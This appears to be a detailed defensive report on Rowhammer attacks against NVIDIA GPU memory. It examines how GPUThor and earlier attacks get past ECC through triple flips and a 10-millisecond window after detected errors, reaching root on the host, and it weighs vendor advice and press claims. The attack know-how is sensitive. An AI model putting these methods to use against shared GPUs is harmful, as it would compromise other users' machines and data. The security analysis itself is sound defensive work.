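On-die ECC makes Rowhammer tests harder to interpret. If a test finds no flips, the cells may have resisted hammering, or the chip may have repaired single-bit flips before the test could detect them. Multi-bit flips remain a risk because on-die ECC can "repair" the wrong bit when too many flip together, as Lin and colleagues note in the GPUHammer paper.

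### How GDDR6 cards seem to store the check bits

NVIDIA doesn't publish the error-correcting code it uses on GDDR6 cards. Earlier research inferred that the cards store 2 check bytes for every 32 bytes of data. For GPUThor, Lin and colleagues hammered an RTX A6000 with ECC on, and the card sometimes repaired two bit flips within the same 32 bytes. A single SECDED code over all 32 bytes could not do that, so they concluded that the card uses two codes, each with 1 check byte protecting 16 bytes of data.

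The calculation below shows that this layout can't provide full SECDED. It assumes a linear code, the usual kind in memory hardware, and is not a published finding.

A block with 16 bytes (128 bits) of data and 8 check bits has 136 bits in total. The 8 check results can form 2⁸ = 256 patterns. One pattern has to mean "no error", and each of the 136 possible single-bit flips must have its own pattern, which leaves 119 to signal an uncorrectable error.

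Pairing any one bit with each of the other 135 gives 135 double flips, each with a different pattern. Only 119 patterns are free, so at least 16 of these double flips must look like a single flip of some third bit, which the hardware would then "repair". Over the whole block, at least 1,088 of the 9,180 possible pairs, or about 12%, would go undetected.

A SECDED code with *r* check bits can cover at most 2ʳ⁻¹ bits, including the check bits themselves. Eight check bits can therefore cover 128 bits, which is too few for a block of 136 (128 data bits plus 8 check bits). Adding a ninth check bit makes the block 137 bits long but raises the limit to 256.

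If the inferred layout is right, two flips could sometimes corrupt data silently, but the GPUThor measurements don't show this. Lin and colleagues recorded 94 detected uncorrectable errors in four banks. If about 12% of double flips went undetected, the team should also have found roughly 13 silent errors. It found one, which involved three flips.

One explanation is that NVIDIA chose a code that misses only pairs of flips that rarely occur in practice. Another is that the two codes cover unequal amounts of data. Nine check bits can protect up to 247 data bits and seven can protect up to 57, so an uneven split could give all 256 bits full SECDED with the same 2 check bytes. Until NVIDIA publishes the design, defenders shouldn't assume that silent corruption always requires three flips.

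### What happens after an error

When ECC repairs a bit, the program continues and the card adds one to an error count. Any user can read that count with `nvidia-smi`, NVIDIA's command-line tool for managing its GPUs.

An uncorrectable error on an RTX A6000 ends every program on the card, including other users' programs, and the card stays unusable until someone resets it. The programs don't stop immediately, and GPUThor exploited the delay.

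During the reset, the card replaces the faulty row of memory with a spare. NVIDIA's *Row Remapping* describes this as a permanent hardware change, available since the Ampere generation. On older cards, according to NVIDIA's *Dynamic Page Retirement*, the driver instead stopped using a page of memory after a double-bit error, and it could retire at most 64 pages.

Data-center cards also limit the damage to other users, which NVIDIA (2022) calls error containment. The GPU ends only the program that encountered the bad data, and the driver immediately takes the affected page out of use. Other programs keep running, and the row can be replaced later, at a convenient reset. Containment occasionally fails, and then the error may affect everything on the card.

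NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* shows which generations have these features:

| GPU | Programs that an uncorrectable error normally stops | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Ampere workstation cards, such as the RTX A6000 | All | Spare row, after a reset |
| Ada cards | All | Spare row, after a reset |
| A100 and H100 | Only the affected one | Page taken out of use, then a spare row at the next reset |
| Data-center Blackwell cards | Only the affected one | The same, and on some cards a spare memory channel |

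The supply of spare rows is limited. Under NVIDIA's *RMA Policy*, a card can qualify for replacement if an uncorrectable error occurs in a bank that has already used eight spares, or once 512 rows have been replaced across the card. In one of NVIDIA's examples, the card has 640 banks with eight spares each, or 5,120 spares in total. If errors are spread across many banks, that card reaches the 512-row limit with about 90% of its spares unused.

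These limits make sense for a few cells that wear out over a card's life. Rowhammer flips bits in cells that otherwise work, and an attacker can look for other vulnerable cells after each repair. Replacing a row takes its vulnerable cells out of use, but the program that caused the error can still run on the card.

An operator may not realize that an attack caused the error, because the system log records code 94 for a contained error and 95 for an uncontained one, whatever the cause. In January 2026, the cloud provider Crusoe told customers in Roark's *How-To Respond to Uncorrectable ECC Errors* that a failure message about an uncorrectable ECC error meant a physical memory fault, and explained how to collect diagnostic information for the support team. This advice is sensible for most failures, but a team that only replaces the card could leave the attacker free to start again on the new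 one.

### GPUHammer

GPUHammer is the clearest example of an attack that SECDED should stop. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar tested three GPUs with system-level ECC off, hammering four banks on each for about 30 hours per bank:

| GPU | Memory | Where it ran | Bit flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A6000 | GDDR6 | Workstation | 8 |
| RTX 3080 | GDDR6 | Laptop | 0 |
| A100 | HBM2e | Cloud | 0 |

The A100's memory has on-die ECC, which could have hidden bit flips, so observing none doesn't prove that none occurred. The laptop card's result is easier to interpret, but it comes from a single card and an early form of the attack.

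The team tested four of the flips on five image-recognition models whose weights were stored as 16-bit numbers. Two flips hit the highest exponent bit of a weight and cut average accuracy from 71.3% to below 0.1%. The other two changed only less significant digits and barely affected average accuracy.

The low figures are the worst results from 50 attempts on each model, which took about half an hour. Using the worst result is a fair way to measure sabotage because an attacker can keep trying. With one of the two damaging flips, the models had lost more than 99% of their accuracy on average after eight attempts.

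None of the flips damaged models that used 32-bit numbers, because none hit the highest exponent bit in that format. The team expected that hammering more banks would eventually flip that bit.

All eight flips on the A6000 were single flips in different rows, so SECDED would have repaired each of them. Slashdot's *NVIDIA Warns Its High-End GPUs May Be Vulnerable to Rowhammer Attacks* reports that the attack stopped working once ECC was on, but the GPUHammer paper doesn't include that test. The paper measures how much ECC slows the card and leaves attacks on ECC-protected GPUs to later work.

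The inference is still strong. The four banks hold about half a gigabyte, or 33.5 million blocks of 16 bytes. Eight flips form 28 pairs, so if the flips fall at random, the chance that any two share a block is less than one in a million.

That chance rises as attacks improve, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of flips: ten times as many flips produce about a hundred times as many pairs. So ECC can look almost perfect against an early attack but much weaker against a later one on the same card.

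### NVIDIA's July 2025 notice

Lin and colleagues told NVIDIA about GPUHammer on 15 January 2025. NVIDIA published its advice on 9 July, according to a Register article that Nussbacher (2025) forwarded to a research computing mailing list in *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. In the notice, NVIDIA pointed out that the attack had succeeded on an A6000 without system-level ECC.

Sims reports in *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* that NVIDIA recommended turning on system-level ECC on its Jetson modules and on its workstation and data-center products from Volta to Blackwell. Cards with on-die ECC use it automatically. NVIDIA explained that the risk depends on the memory device, platform, design and system settings (quoted in The Hacker News, 2025), and its notice didn't classify products as safe or unsafe.

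This was good advice for the attack known at the time. After GPUThor, OSG told its sites not to treat ECC as a complete defence.

TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* passed on commands for enabling and verifying ECC. On Linux, the whole procedure is:

1. Run `nvidia-smi -q -d ECC` and find the ECC mode. "N/A" means that the card doesn't support the setting.
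2. If ECC is off, run `nvidia-smi -e 1` as root. This changes every supported GPU in the machine unless the command names one.
3. Restart the machine.
4. Run the first command again and check that the "Current" mode is "Enabled".

After step 2, the tool shows the "Pending" ECC mode as "Enabled", but the card runs without ECC until the restart in the last step. An inventory script that reads the pending mode instead of the current one would list an unprotected card as protected.

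Only an administrator can change the ECC mode, so an ordinary program can't turn ECC off before attacking. An attacker with root could change it or falsify what `nvidia-smi` displays. On many servers, an administrator can also read the setting through the baseboard management controller, a separate processor that runs independently of the operating system, so its reading is more trustworthy when someone may have compromised the host.

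### Memory and speed

On a GDDR6 card, ECC stores its check bytes in ordinary memory. It uses two bytes of every 32, or 6.25%, which is about 3 GB on a 48 GB card such as the A6000. A job that needs 46 GB fits on that card only with ECC off. HBM has separate space for check bits, so ECC doesn't reduce usable memory on HBM cards.

ECC also slows GDDR6 cards, because the check bytes are in a separate region and the controller has to fetch them as well as the data. On their A6000, Lin and colleagues measured these costs:

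| What they measured | Loss with ECC on |
|---|---|
| Speed of machine-learning programs | 3–10% |
| Memory bandwidth | Up to 12% |

A program that mostly calculates should slow down less than one that constantly reads new data. Even at the top of the range, an operator with ten cards loses about one card's worth of work. These figures come from one model of card, so an operator with a different card should measure the slowdown on its own programs.

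Stronger codes could handle more bit flips, but *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM*, a study by NVIDIA's researchers, explains that GPUs' wide memory connections make some of the stronger methods used elsewhere expensive and impractical. The researchers used neutron beams to study naturally occurring memory errors and proposed codes that reduce the risk of silent corruption by up to five orders of magnitude compared with SECDED. SECDED's weakness against multi-bit errors was therefore known before anyone used Rowhammer on a GPU.

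On a shared GDDR6 card, the overhead of ECC is small compared with the risk of a takeover. Turning ECC off is easier to justify on a machine that runs only trusted programs and needs the 3 GB of memory ECC takes up. Even then, it removes protection against ordinary memory errors, which can spoil a long calculation without anyone noticing.

### ECC on rented GPUs

Some cloud customers can't turn ECC on. Lin and colleagues rented the A4000, A4500 and A5000 cards they used for GPUThor from an unnamed provider, which did not let them enable it. This is evidence about only one provider, but all three cards produced bit flips, and the A5000 was the most vulnerable card in the study, so these are among the cards for which ECC matters most.

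The GPUHammer paper notes that Amazon's and Google's clouds let customers disable ECC from inside their virtual machines. Another provider, Hyperstack, explains how to switch it on or off in its guide *ECC on NVIDIA H100 PCIe VMs*. Turning off the system-level setting removes one of two layers on an H100, where on-die ECC stays active, but it would remove the only layer on a rented A6000.

The ECC mode also persists after a restart. If one customer turns ECC off and the provider doesn't restore it, the next customer could receive a card with ECC off. Providers should reset the mode between customers, and customers should check it, which they can normally do by running `nvidia-smi` inside a virtual machine that has a whole GPU.

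## How multi-bit flips get past ECC

ECC would be enough to stop Rowhammer if flips were rare and random. If one block of memory in a million contained a flipped bit, about one in two trillion would contain two flips, and one in six quintillion would contain three. SECDED repairs a single flip and reports a double one, so only triple flips should be dangerous. An attacker looking for a triple flip would first hit about three million double flips, each of which should stop the program and leave a record.

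Researchers have found three flaws in this argument. On CPUs, they showed that an attacker can find three flips in the same block without ever causing a double flip. GPUThor then showed that flips are no longer rare on some GPUs, and that a program can briefly keep using wrong data after ECC detects it.

### ECCploit, ECC.fail and Phoenix

*ECCploit* (2018), by the VUSec security group at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, found that attackers can use ECC's corrections to locate vulnerable bits. Reading a block takes measurably longer when the hardware has to correct a bit in it, so an attacker can find these bits one at a time. The attacker never flips two bits in the same block together during this search, so nothing crashes. Once the attacker knows of three vulnerable bits in one block, they can flip all three at once.

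Finding suitable flips took between 32 minutes and a week, depending on how clearly the attacker could observe ECC correcting errors. The group used four DDR3 machines, one with an AMD processor and three with Intel processors. VUSec still advised owners to keep ECC on. The paper on the attack, *Exploiting Correcting Codes* (Cojocar, Razavi and colleagues, 2019), concludes that ECC reduces the attack surface but doesn't prevent reliable attacks.

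Kamadan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ECC.fail*, attacked newer Intel servers with DDR4 memory and ECC enabled. They needed about 2.5 hours to flip bits without crashing the machine. They then corrupted a public key in memory, and the server accepted messages not signed with the original key pair.

On these servers, two flips are often enough to cause a wrong repair. Intel's code has a minimum distance of four, like SECDED, but it is also designed to repair several wrong bits from one faulty memory chip. Two flips can probably produce the same error pattern as a chip fault, in which case the hardware changes two more bits and produces a valid but wrong block.

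The third attack, Phoenix, targeted DDR5 memory with on-die ECC. The researchers, from ETH Zürich and Google, said they had proved that on-die ECC "does not stop RowHammer" (The Hacker News, *Phoenix RowHammer Attack Bypasses Advanced DDR5 Memory Protections in 109 Seconds*, 2025). They tested 15 SK Hynix modules on one AMD platform, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern memory is still vulnerable to Rowhammer vulnerabilities*. Kaspersky's *Phoenix* says the weakness in SK Hynix's Target Row Refresh will probably be easy to fix. The researchers told The Hacker News that tripling the refresh rate stopped the flips on the test machines (*RowHammer Attack*, 2025).

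| | ECCploit | ECC.fail | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | DDR3 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Where ECC runs | Memory controller | Memory controller | Memory chip |
| Time reported | 32 minutes to a week to find suitable flips | About 2.5 hours to flip bits without a crash | 109 seconds for the attack |

These results suggested that GPU ECC could be vulnerable too, but they didn't show that it was weak in practice. An attacker needs several vulnerable bits in the same block, and the early GPU attacks produced too few flips for that.

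### GPUThor with ECC off

Lin and colleagues first measured how many bits they could flip with ECC off. They hammered four banks on each of four Ampere workstation cards. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that they hammered each bank for 24 hours. Even the least vulnerable card produced about 4,500 times as many flips per gigabyte as GPUHammer, which produced 16.

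The team found 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte blocks, the size that one ECC code seems to protect. The table compares the number of double flips with the number expected by chance. The chance figures are calculated from the team's counts and do not appear in the paper.

| Card | Flips per gigabyte | Flips per bank | Double flips per bank, by chance | Double flips per bank, observed |
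|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 23,597 | 66 | 77 |
| RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 14,311 | 12 | 13 |
| RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 4,689 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 4,548 | 2.5 | 3.3 |

If *n* flips are spread at random over *N* blocks, about *n*² ÷ 2*N* pairs should share a block. The counts imply that a bank on the A5000 holds 64 MB, or 4.2 million blocks, so 23,597 flips should produce about 66 pairs.

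The observed numbers are close to these estimates but slightly higher on every card, as would happen if some parts of the memory were weaker than others. This supports the assumption that flips fall roughly at random, but flips were not as rare as assumed.

On the A6000, GPUThor produced about 7,000 times as many flips per bank as GPUHammer, and therefore about 50 million times as many pairs. This single improvement in the attack was enough to make ECC inadequate. ECC had been adequate against GDDRHammer's rate of roughly 100 flips per bank. Hammering an entire A6000 at that rate would have produced less than one double flip by chance.

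By the same arithmetic, if better memory protection cut the number of flips to a tenth, double flips would fall to about a hundredth and triple flips to about a thousandth. ECC could then work well again on memory that still had some Rowhammer flips.

### GPUThor with ECC on

Lin and colleagues could test ECC only on their own RTX A6000, not on the three rented cards. Searching one bank for uncorrectable errors by hammering it took about a day for each test data pattern. Across four banks, they recorded 94 detected uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption.

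The 94 errors exceed the 53 double flips that the team found on an A6000 with ECC off. The paper doesn't explain the difference. With ECC off, the count varied from 5 to 26 per bank, so the choice of banks could account for much of the difference. Flips in the check bytes, which GDDR6 cards keep in the same kind of memory as the data, could add a few more.

Either kind of error can give an attacker control of the GPU page table.

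#### A repair that makes the data worse

The silent corruption came from three flipped bits, which the card's ECC decoded as a single-bit error. The attempted correction flipped a fourth bit, and the program continued.

The positions of the three flips determine which fourth bit the card will change, so an attacker who has found those flips can work out the final value in advance.

This triple flip was located where it could redirect a page-table entry. Since the card never stopped the program, Lin and colleagues had as much time as they needed. They gained root on the host with the GPUBreach method, which works even with the IOMMU on.

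#### An error detected too late

When two bits flip in one block, ECC detects the error, but on the A6000, programs already running on the GPU continue for about 10 milliseconds before the driver ends them. During that time, they can read the wrong data. If the error is in a page table, the GPU also uses the corrupted entry to translate addresses.

The card also tries to repair these errors, but can't do so correctly. Each of the 94 errors left between 2 and 13 wrong bits, about five on average, usually including the two original flips. In 26 of the errors, there were flips in a part of the page-table entry that an attacker could use.

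An administrator cannot respond within ten milliseconds, but a program on the GPU can act in that time. With the IOMMU off, the team needed less than 1 millisecond to change the host kernel's record of their program's rights. Those rights belong to a process on the CPU, so the team kept root access after the GPU program ended.

The DDR4 servers in ECC.fail crash when they detect an uncorrectable error, so an attacker has to avoid causing one. On the A6000, an attacker can exploit these errors. Lin and colleagues attribute the delay to the driver, so NVIDIA may be able to shorten it with an update. Such an update would not help against triple flips, because ECC doesn't report them as uncorrectable.

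#### Why replacing the faulty row doesn't stop the attack

After an uncorrectable error, the card replaces the row, which should remove the flips the attacker has just found. The team prevented this during its measurements by changing the card's stored settings, which an ordinary program couldn't do.

An attacker can also use up a bank's spare rows, so that later errors there remain even after a restart. On the A6000, this took less than 18 hours of hammering. Alternatively, the attacker can find the vulnerable bits separately, as in ECCploit, so that the search causes no uncorrectable errors. Lin and colleagues used this method for their attack, and the search took about four days.

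Row replacement therefore delays the attack by hours or days. An operator should take a card out of service once it reports that it can no longer replace rows, because its remaining faults are then permanent and an attacker can trigger them repeatedly.

### The one-minute takeover was with ECC off

Many reports on GPUThor mention a takeover in about a minute. That figure is correct, but it comes from the experiments with ECC off.

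| RTX A6000 | ECC off, GPUHammer's hammering | ECC off, GPUThor's hammering | ECC on, GPUThor's hammering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 21.9 hours | 0.8 minutes | About 4 days |
| Takeover of GPU memory | 0.3 minutes | 0.3 minutes | Under 2 minutes |

송 (2026), in *엔비디아 워크스테이션 GPU, ECC 뚫려 루트 권한까지…GPUThor 공격 공개*, an article on the Korean news site Wikitree, combines two results by summarising GPUThor as breaking through ECC and cutting the time to root from 21.9 hours to 1.1 minutes. Both times are for an A6000 without ECC, and the speedup comes from better hammering.

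Only one of the four cards ever ran with ECC on, but The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) reports that the attack gained root on all four with ECC on. The article also presents the 387 double flips and two triple flips as results with ECC on. TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (2026) likewise attributes the two triple flips to ECC-protected memory, but both occurred on the A5000 with ECC off.

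Kaspersky's *GPUThor* (2026), by contrast, understates the attack. It states that the researchers claimed they could run code of their choice with ECC on but couldn't demonstrate it. The paper reports that they gained root on the host with ECC on, which lets an attacker run any code.

The Hacker News reports 11 uncorrectable errors and one silent corruption from a single bank, with an uncorrectable error every two hours. These figures probably come from an earlier version of the paper. The published version covers four banks and reports about one an hour.

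ECC slowed the attack on the A6000 from one minute to four days, a factor of about 5,000, which gives a defender much more time to notice it. Many of the flips found during those four days would have raised the card's count of corrected errors. *Towards Remote Attestation of Microarchitectural Attacks* (2026) points out that searching for usable flips also triggers detectable errors on CPUs. With ECC off, a GPU has no count of corrected errors, and the attack could be over before anyone looked at a log.

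An attacker could also spread the four days of searching over several sessions, because vulnerable bits stay in the same place on a given card. They would need to get the same card each time, which is easy on a workstation and harder in a large cloud.

### Denial of service

An attacker who only wants to disrupt a shared A6000 GPU doesn't need to corrupt a page table or cause a triple bit flip, because any uncorrectable error stops the whole GPU until it is reset.

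Lin and colleagues estimate how much working time the GPU would lose to this. They caused 23.5 uncorrectable errors per day of hammering, or one every 1.02 hours. They take the recovery time, 0.3 hours, from a study of data-center GPUs in which operators had to reset the whole machine. Each cycle of hammering and recovery therefore lasts 1.32 hours, and the GPU is unavailable for 0.3 ÷ 1.32 = 22.7% of the time, or about 5.5 hours a day.

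The result depends heavily on the two inputs. The second and third rows here apply the same formula to other cases:

| Case | Time between errors | Recovery time | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A6000, as Lin and colleagues calculate it | 1.02 hours | 18 minutes | 22.7% |
| A6000 in a workstation that restarts in 5 minutes | 1.02 hours | 5 minutes | 7.5% |
| A5000, at the error rate the team expects with ECC on | 20 minutes | 18 minutes | 47% |

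Errors can waste more time through lost work than through downtime. If they occur at random about once an hour, a job that needs eight hours without interruption would finish only about once in 2,500 attempts. A job that saves its progress every ten minutes would lose only a few minutes of work per error, plus the recovery time.

The true figure could also be higher than 22.7%, which is based on the assumption that the attacker has to find a new error each time. Once a bank has run out of spare rows, an attacker could return to a known fault, and the next crash might come much sooner.

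This attack works because ECC is on. With ECC off, a double flip wouldn't stop the card but would corrupt data in memory without warning. Most operators should prefer the crash because it is visible and happens while the attacker's program is running, which narrows down who could have caused it.

Lin and colleagues also point out a financial risk for NVIDIA. Their A6000 qualified for a warranty replacement after its ninth uncorrectable error in one bank. Judging by the flip counts, the A5000 would reach this point too. An owner could therefore wear out a working card on purpose and ask for a new one.

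### One card and one silent error

All the evidence that GPUThor can get past ECC comes from one RTX A6000. The team hammered four of its roughly 384 banks, about 1% of the memory. Other A6000s could be more or less vulnerable, since GDDRHammer found large differences between cards of this model.

The evidence for the two kinds of error is also uneven. It is strong for the attack that uses detected errors, because the team found 26 suitable errors in four banks. An attacker on a similar card could expect to find one fairly quickly.

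The attack that uses silent corruption depends on a single triple flip, and the team may have been lucky to find it. If flips fell at random, four banks with this many double flips would have about a 7% chance of containing a triple flip. At that rate, an attacker who needed a day for each bank would have to hammer for almost two months on average to find one. Triple flips may be more common than this estimate, since the A5000 had two where chance would predict about 0.5, but these counts are too small to be sure.

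This uncertainty matters most to owners who have turned on both settings, because the team gained root with the IOMMU on only through the silent error. That result suggests that ECC and the IOMMU together can fail on an A6000. The time an attacker would typically need is unknown.

The experiments also assumed conditions that favour the attacker. With ECC on, the team attacked a card that no one else was using. On a busy shared card, other users' programs would make it harder to predict which parts of memory the driver will assign. As in GPUBreach, the team assumed that an attacker could find the address of the kernel's data by other published methods. Neither requirement offers much protection on a workstation where the attacker's program can wait until the card is idle.

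Another gap in the evidence is that the team couldn't test some cards, including the A5000, with ECC on. With ECC off, the A5000 had almost six times as many double flips as the A6000, and it was the only card with triple flips. It would probably also do worse than the A6000 with ECC on, but nobody has published that test.

### Code release and replication

The Next Web and TechRadar reported that the team would release its code on 15 November 2026, the first day of the conference where it was due to present the paper. The paper states that the code will be available but gives no date. As of early December, there appear to be no public reports that the code was released or that another team has reproduced the attack.

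So far, only one team has reported the result with ECC on. NVIDIA seems to take it seriously, since its August advice on GPUThor added the IOMMU to its earlier recommendation of ECC. Independent tests on the A5000 and more A6000s would be most useful, because they could show how often triple flips occur.

The missing code isn't reliable protection for owners, because the paper explains the method and GPUBreach's code has been public since at least April 2026. Lin and colleagues reused that code for the takeover with ECC off.

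## Which accelerators are exposed under each combination of settings

On the RTX A6000, researchers have gained root on the host under all four combinations of the two settings:

| IOMMU | ECC | GPU memory | Host | Availability of the card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Full access | Root, by writing directly to kernel memory | Flips alone don't stop the card |
| On | Off | Full access | Root, through flaws in NVIDIA's driver | Flips alone don't stop the card |
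| Off | On | Full access, but only for about 10 milliseconds if ECC detects the error | Root, through detected or silent errors | An attacker can stop the card about once an hour |
| On | On | Full access, but only for about 10 milliseconds if ECC detects the error | Root, through one silent error | An attacker can stop the card about once an hour |

The IOMMU setting changes only the host column, while ECC affects all three columns. The lower rows have less evidence behind them. Three teams have taken over GPU memory with ECC off, on five card models in total. The results with ECC on come from one team and one card, and the root access in the last row depends on a single triple bit flip.

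With both settings on, a detected error could still expose secrets on the card. The IOMMU allows the GPU to write to a program's own host buffer. An A6000 can send roughly 25 GB per second to the host, so in 10 milliseconds the program could copy about 250 MB of GPU memory into that buffer, and a private key takes up only a few kilobytes. This is a calculation, not a published attack, and Lin and colleagues tested ECC only on a card that nobody else was using.

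### NVIDIA's statement on DMA isolation

According to OSG, NVIDIA advises in its August 2026 guidance that properly configured DMA isolation "can block or substantially limit" the demonstrated attack on the host. This partly conflicts with the last row of the table.

NVIDIA's statement fits the attack that uses detected errors, which were 26 of the 27 usable errors on the A6000. That attack writes directly to kernel memory, which the IOMMU prevents. With the IOMMU on, an attacker needs both a much rarer silent error and a flaw in the driver, so "substantially limit" is a fair description.

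Lin and colleagues used the silent error to gain root with the IOMMU on, so it is wrong to say that the IOMMU blocks this attack. Adding "properly configured" doesn't correct the claim, because the attack tampers with buffers that the card needs for normal operation, and a stricter IOMMU setting wouldn't stop that.

The IOMMU may also protect less against detected errors than it now appears to. Lin and colleagues call it "challenging" to fit the GPUBreach method into 10 milliseconds, but they don't show that it is impossible. A faster version could let attackers use some of the other 26 errors with the IOMMU and ECC both on.

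### GDDR6 cards from the Ampere generation

All the published flips in GPU cards' own memory come from GDDR6 cards of NVIDIA's Ampere generation, but some Ampere cards with GDDR6 have shown none:

| Memory | Models with flips | Models tested without flips |
|---|---|---|
| GDDR6, Ampere | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000, RTX 3060 | RTX 3080 (laptop), A10 |
| GDDR6, Ada | None | RTX 2000 to 6000 Ada, L4, L40 |
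| GDDR6X | None | RTX 4090 |
| HBM2 and HBM2e | None | A30, A100 |

Most of the results showing no bit flips come from an appendix to the GPUThor paper. Lin and colleagues rented the cards from cloud providers and hammered 1 GB of memory on each, at every intensity the attack allows.

The A4000 and the laptop RTX 3080 have the same GPU chip and both use GDDR6 memory. GPUThor produced about 72,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the A4000 and none on the laptop card. The A10 has the same GPU chip as the A4500, A5000 and A6000 but showed no flips. An owner therefore can't tell from the GPU generation and memory type alone whether a card is vulnerable.

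The memory chips probably account for the laptop card's result. The GPUHammer paper suggests that the laptop card's GDDR6 chips differ from the A6000's and need more activations before bits flip. The A10's result is harder to interpret because the appendix doesn't state whether ECC was on during the test. NVIDIA turns ECC on by default for data-center cards such as the A10, and if it was on, it could have hidden single-bit flips.

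OSG told its sites that their shared pool had included A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, and that NVIDIA had not identified either model as vulnerable. The A10 has been through one test, but none of the GPU Rowhammer papers reports testing an RTX 2080 Ti. That card belongs to the older Turing generation, which lacks a cache instruction that GPUHammer used. An attacker would need another way around the cache, which would make an attack harder but not rule it out.

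#### Consumer cards without ECC

The RTX 3060 is the only consumer card with published bit flips. GeForge produced nearly six times as many on it as on an A6000. Like most consumer cards, it has no ECC, so only the first two rows of the table, where ECC is off, apply to it.

Wan and colleagues reached the host from the RTX 3060 with the IOMMU off. GPUBreach's method would probably reach it from the same card with the IOMMU on, because the driver flaws it uses don't depend on the card. For GPUThor, Lin and colleagues ran an exploit built on GPUBreach's code, with real bit flips, on the RTX A4000, A4500, A5000 and A6000, but they don't report trying it on an RTX 3060.

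Of the two defences, RTX 3060 owners can therefore use only the IOMMU, which gives the host partial protection. The same is probably true of similar cards, such as the RTX 3070, although the papers don't report tests on them. The GDDRHammer and GeForge teams believe that any system with a modern GDDR6 GPU may be susceptible. It is reasonable to assume this of an untested card as a precaution, but current attacks have failed on several GDDR6 models.

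### Newer GDDR6, GDDR6X and GDDR7

The evidence is strongest for the RTX 6000 Ada, because two teams tested it. Hu and colleagues found no bit flips on eight of these cards, but found them on 16 of 17 A6000s. That difference is too large to be chance. Testing eight cards can't rule out that a minority of RTX 6000 Ada cards are vulnerable, however. If 30% were, a random sample of eight would include none of them about 6% of the time.

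Hu and colleagues list the card's memory as GDDR6X, but Lin and colleagues list it as GDDR6. The type matters because Lin and colleagues suggest that some GDDR6X cards may resist hammering by using Refresh Management, which requires the memory controller to count the activations in each bank and, at a set limit, give the memory time to refresh vulnerable rows. If the Ada card uses ordinary GDDR6, a better form of Target Row Refresh may be the likelier explanation for the missing flips.

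The GPUThor appendix lists one GDDR6X model, the RTX 4090. Tom's Hardware reported in April 2026 that researchers had also tried and failed to compromise GDDR7 cards. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues list a GDDR7 card among those they tested, so the news report is weak evidence.

GDDR7 cards such as the RTX 5090 also have on-die ECC, which can hide single-bit flips from a test. Lin and colleagues expect GDDR7 to remain vulnerable to multi-bit flips, based on the Phoenix attack on DDR5 memory, but nobody appears to have shown such flips on a GDDR7 card.

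### What a test without flips can establish

According to CyberInsider, NVIDIA notes in its summary of these results that researchers saw no bit flips on the GDDR6X and HBM2e devices they tested "using the same patterns". This leaves open whether a different attack would work.

In the GPUHammer experiments, the first method of hammering the A6000 produced no bit flips, but a small change to the method produced eight. If the team had stopped after the first attempt, the A6000 would have looked as safe from Rowhammer as the A100.

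All four workstation models in which GPUThor caused many bit flips had already shown some under GPUHammer's weaker method, between 19 and 658 in four banks. The papers report no model that had flips under GPUThor but none under GPUHammer. The laptop RTX 3080 had none under either. A test that finds no flips is therefore some reassurance, especially if a stronger attack also causes none.

Even if the hammering method suits the card, finding no flips in 1 GB of memory doesn't prove that the card is safe. Suppose a 24 GB card has an average of three vulnerable bits per gigabyte, scattered at random. A test of 1 GB would find none about 5% of the time. The whole card would have 72 such bits, and if 9.2% of them were usable against page tables, as in GDDRHammer, an attacker would have six or seven to choose from.

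Cards of the same model vary too. One of the 17 A6000s that Hu and colleagues tested showed no flips, and a team that tested only that card could have wrongly concluded that the model was immune.

### A100 and later accelerators with HBM

Researchers have flipped bits in HBM2 chips in the laboratory, so HBM isn't immune by design. Hu and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found Rowhammer in HBM2 chips. In the GPUHammer paper, Lin and colleagues cite tests in which flipping a bit took around 20,000 activations. Those tests measured how weak the cells are by using special equipment to control the memory directly, so they don't show whether a program on a GPU could cause bit flips.

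That figure helps explain why GPUHammer found no bit flips on the A100. To evade Target Row Refresh, GPUHammer had to divide its activations among many rows, so each row on the A6000 received only about 16,000 between refreshes. That was barely enough, because the eight flips on the A6000 needed between about 12,000 and 16,000. If the A100 allowed a similar rate and its cells needed 20,000, GPUHammer would have failed there even without any other protection.

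The same explanation doesn't work for GPUThor and the A30, which uses HBM2. GPUThor activates the rows that cause flips up to 6.6 times as often as GPUHammer. At the A6000's timing, that is about 108,000 activations between refreshes, or five times the laboratory figure. If the A30 allowed a similar rate, something other than strong cells probably prevented or hid the flips. It could be a form of Target Row Refresh that GPUThor doesn't evade, or error correction.

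GDDRHammer and GeForge state that the A100 and H100 are not currently affected, and that their on-die ECC "likely masks" single bit flips. For the H100 this is an expectation, because none of the GPU Rowhammer papers reports testing one. The papers also report no tests on the newer data-center accelerators with HBM that run many of the largest AI models.

GPUThor's success against the A6000's ECC may not carry over to HBM3. Hu and colleagues say HBM3's on-die code adds 32 check bits to every 272 bits of data, or about 12%. The A6000 appears to add 8 check bits to every 128 bits of data, or about 6%. HBM3 chips can also signal that they have corrected several errors at once, which suggests their code can repair more than one flip. By contrast, Lin and colleagues say the on-die ECC on these GPUs can correct only one flip and detect two.

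In the GPUThor paper, Lin and colleagues warn that silent errors would still permit a takeover on the A100 and later data-center cards, although error containment would make it harder to disrupt other users. This holds if an attacker can produce a triple flip on these cards, but no one has yet published evidence of even a single flip on one.

NVIDIA recommends its data-center products for environments that need higher assurance. The limited test results support this for cards with HBM. But the data-center line also includes GDDR6 cards such as the A10, L4 and L40, for which the only evidence is that one attack found no bit flips in 1 GB of memory.

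### AMD and other vendors

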